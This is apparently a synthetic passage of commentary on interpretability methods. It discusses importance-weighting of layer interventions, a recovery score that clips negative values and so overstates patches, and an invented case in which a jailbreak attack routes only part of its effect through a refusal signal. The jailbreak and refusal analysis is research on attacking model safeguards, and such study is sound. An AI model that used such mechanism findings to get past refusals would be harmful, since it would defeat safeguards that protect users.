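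The experimenter can also test interventions that look interesting more often without changing the claim. To do this, they weight each result by the intervention's probability under Π, divided by the share of tests that used it. If Π gives each of 28 layers an equal chance but half the tests used layer 12, each result from layer 12 gets a weight of (1/28)/(1/2), or 1/14. The weights stay bounded as long as some fixed share of the tests is still drawn from Π.

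Asiaee's recovery score for patching counts any negative value as 0, which would need to change for work on refusal. If a patch had a recovery of 0.4 on half of the requests and −0.4 on the other half, the true average would be 0, but the score would average 0.2. A patch that repairs some jailbreaks and makes others worse would appear to help. Rescaling the score so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 would avoid this.

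Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantees cover only the chosen score and distributions, and can't show that an experiment measures the mechanism of interest. In the invented example, enough tests could establish that forcing the signal low gives very nearly 95% compliance. The attack would still get only 9.3 of its 58 points through that signal. To find this out, researchers would have to measure the signal while the attack is running.
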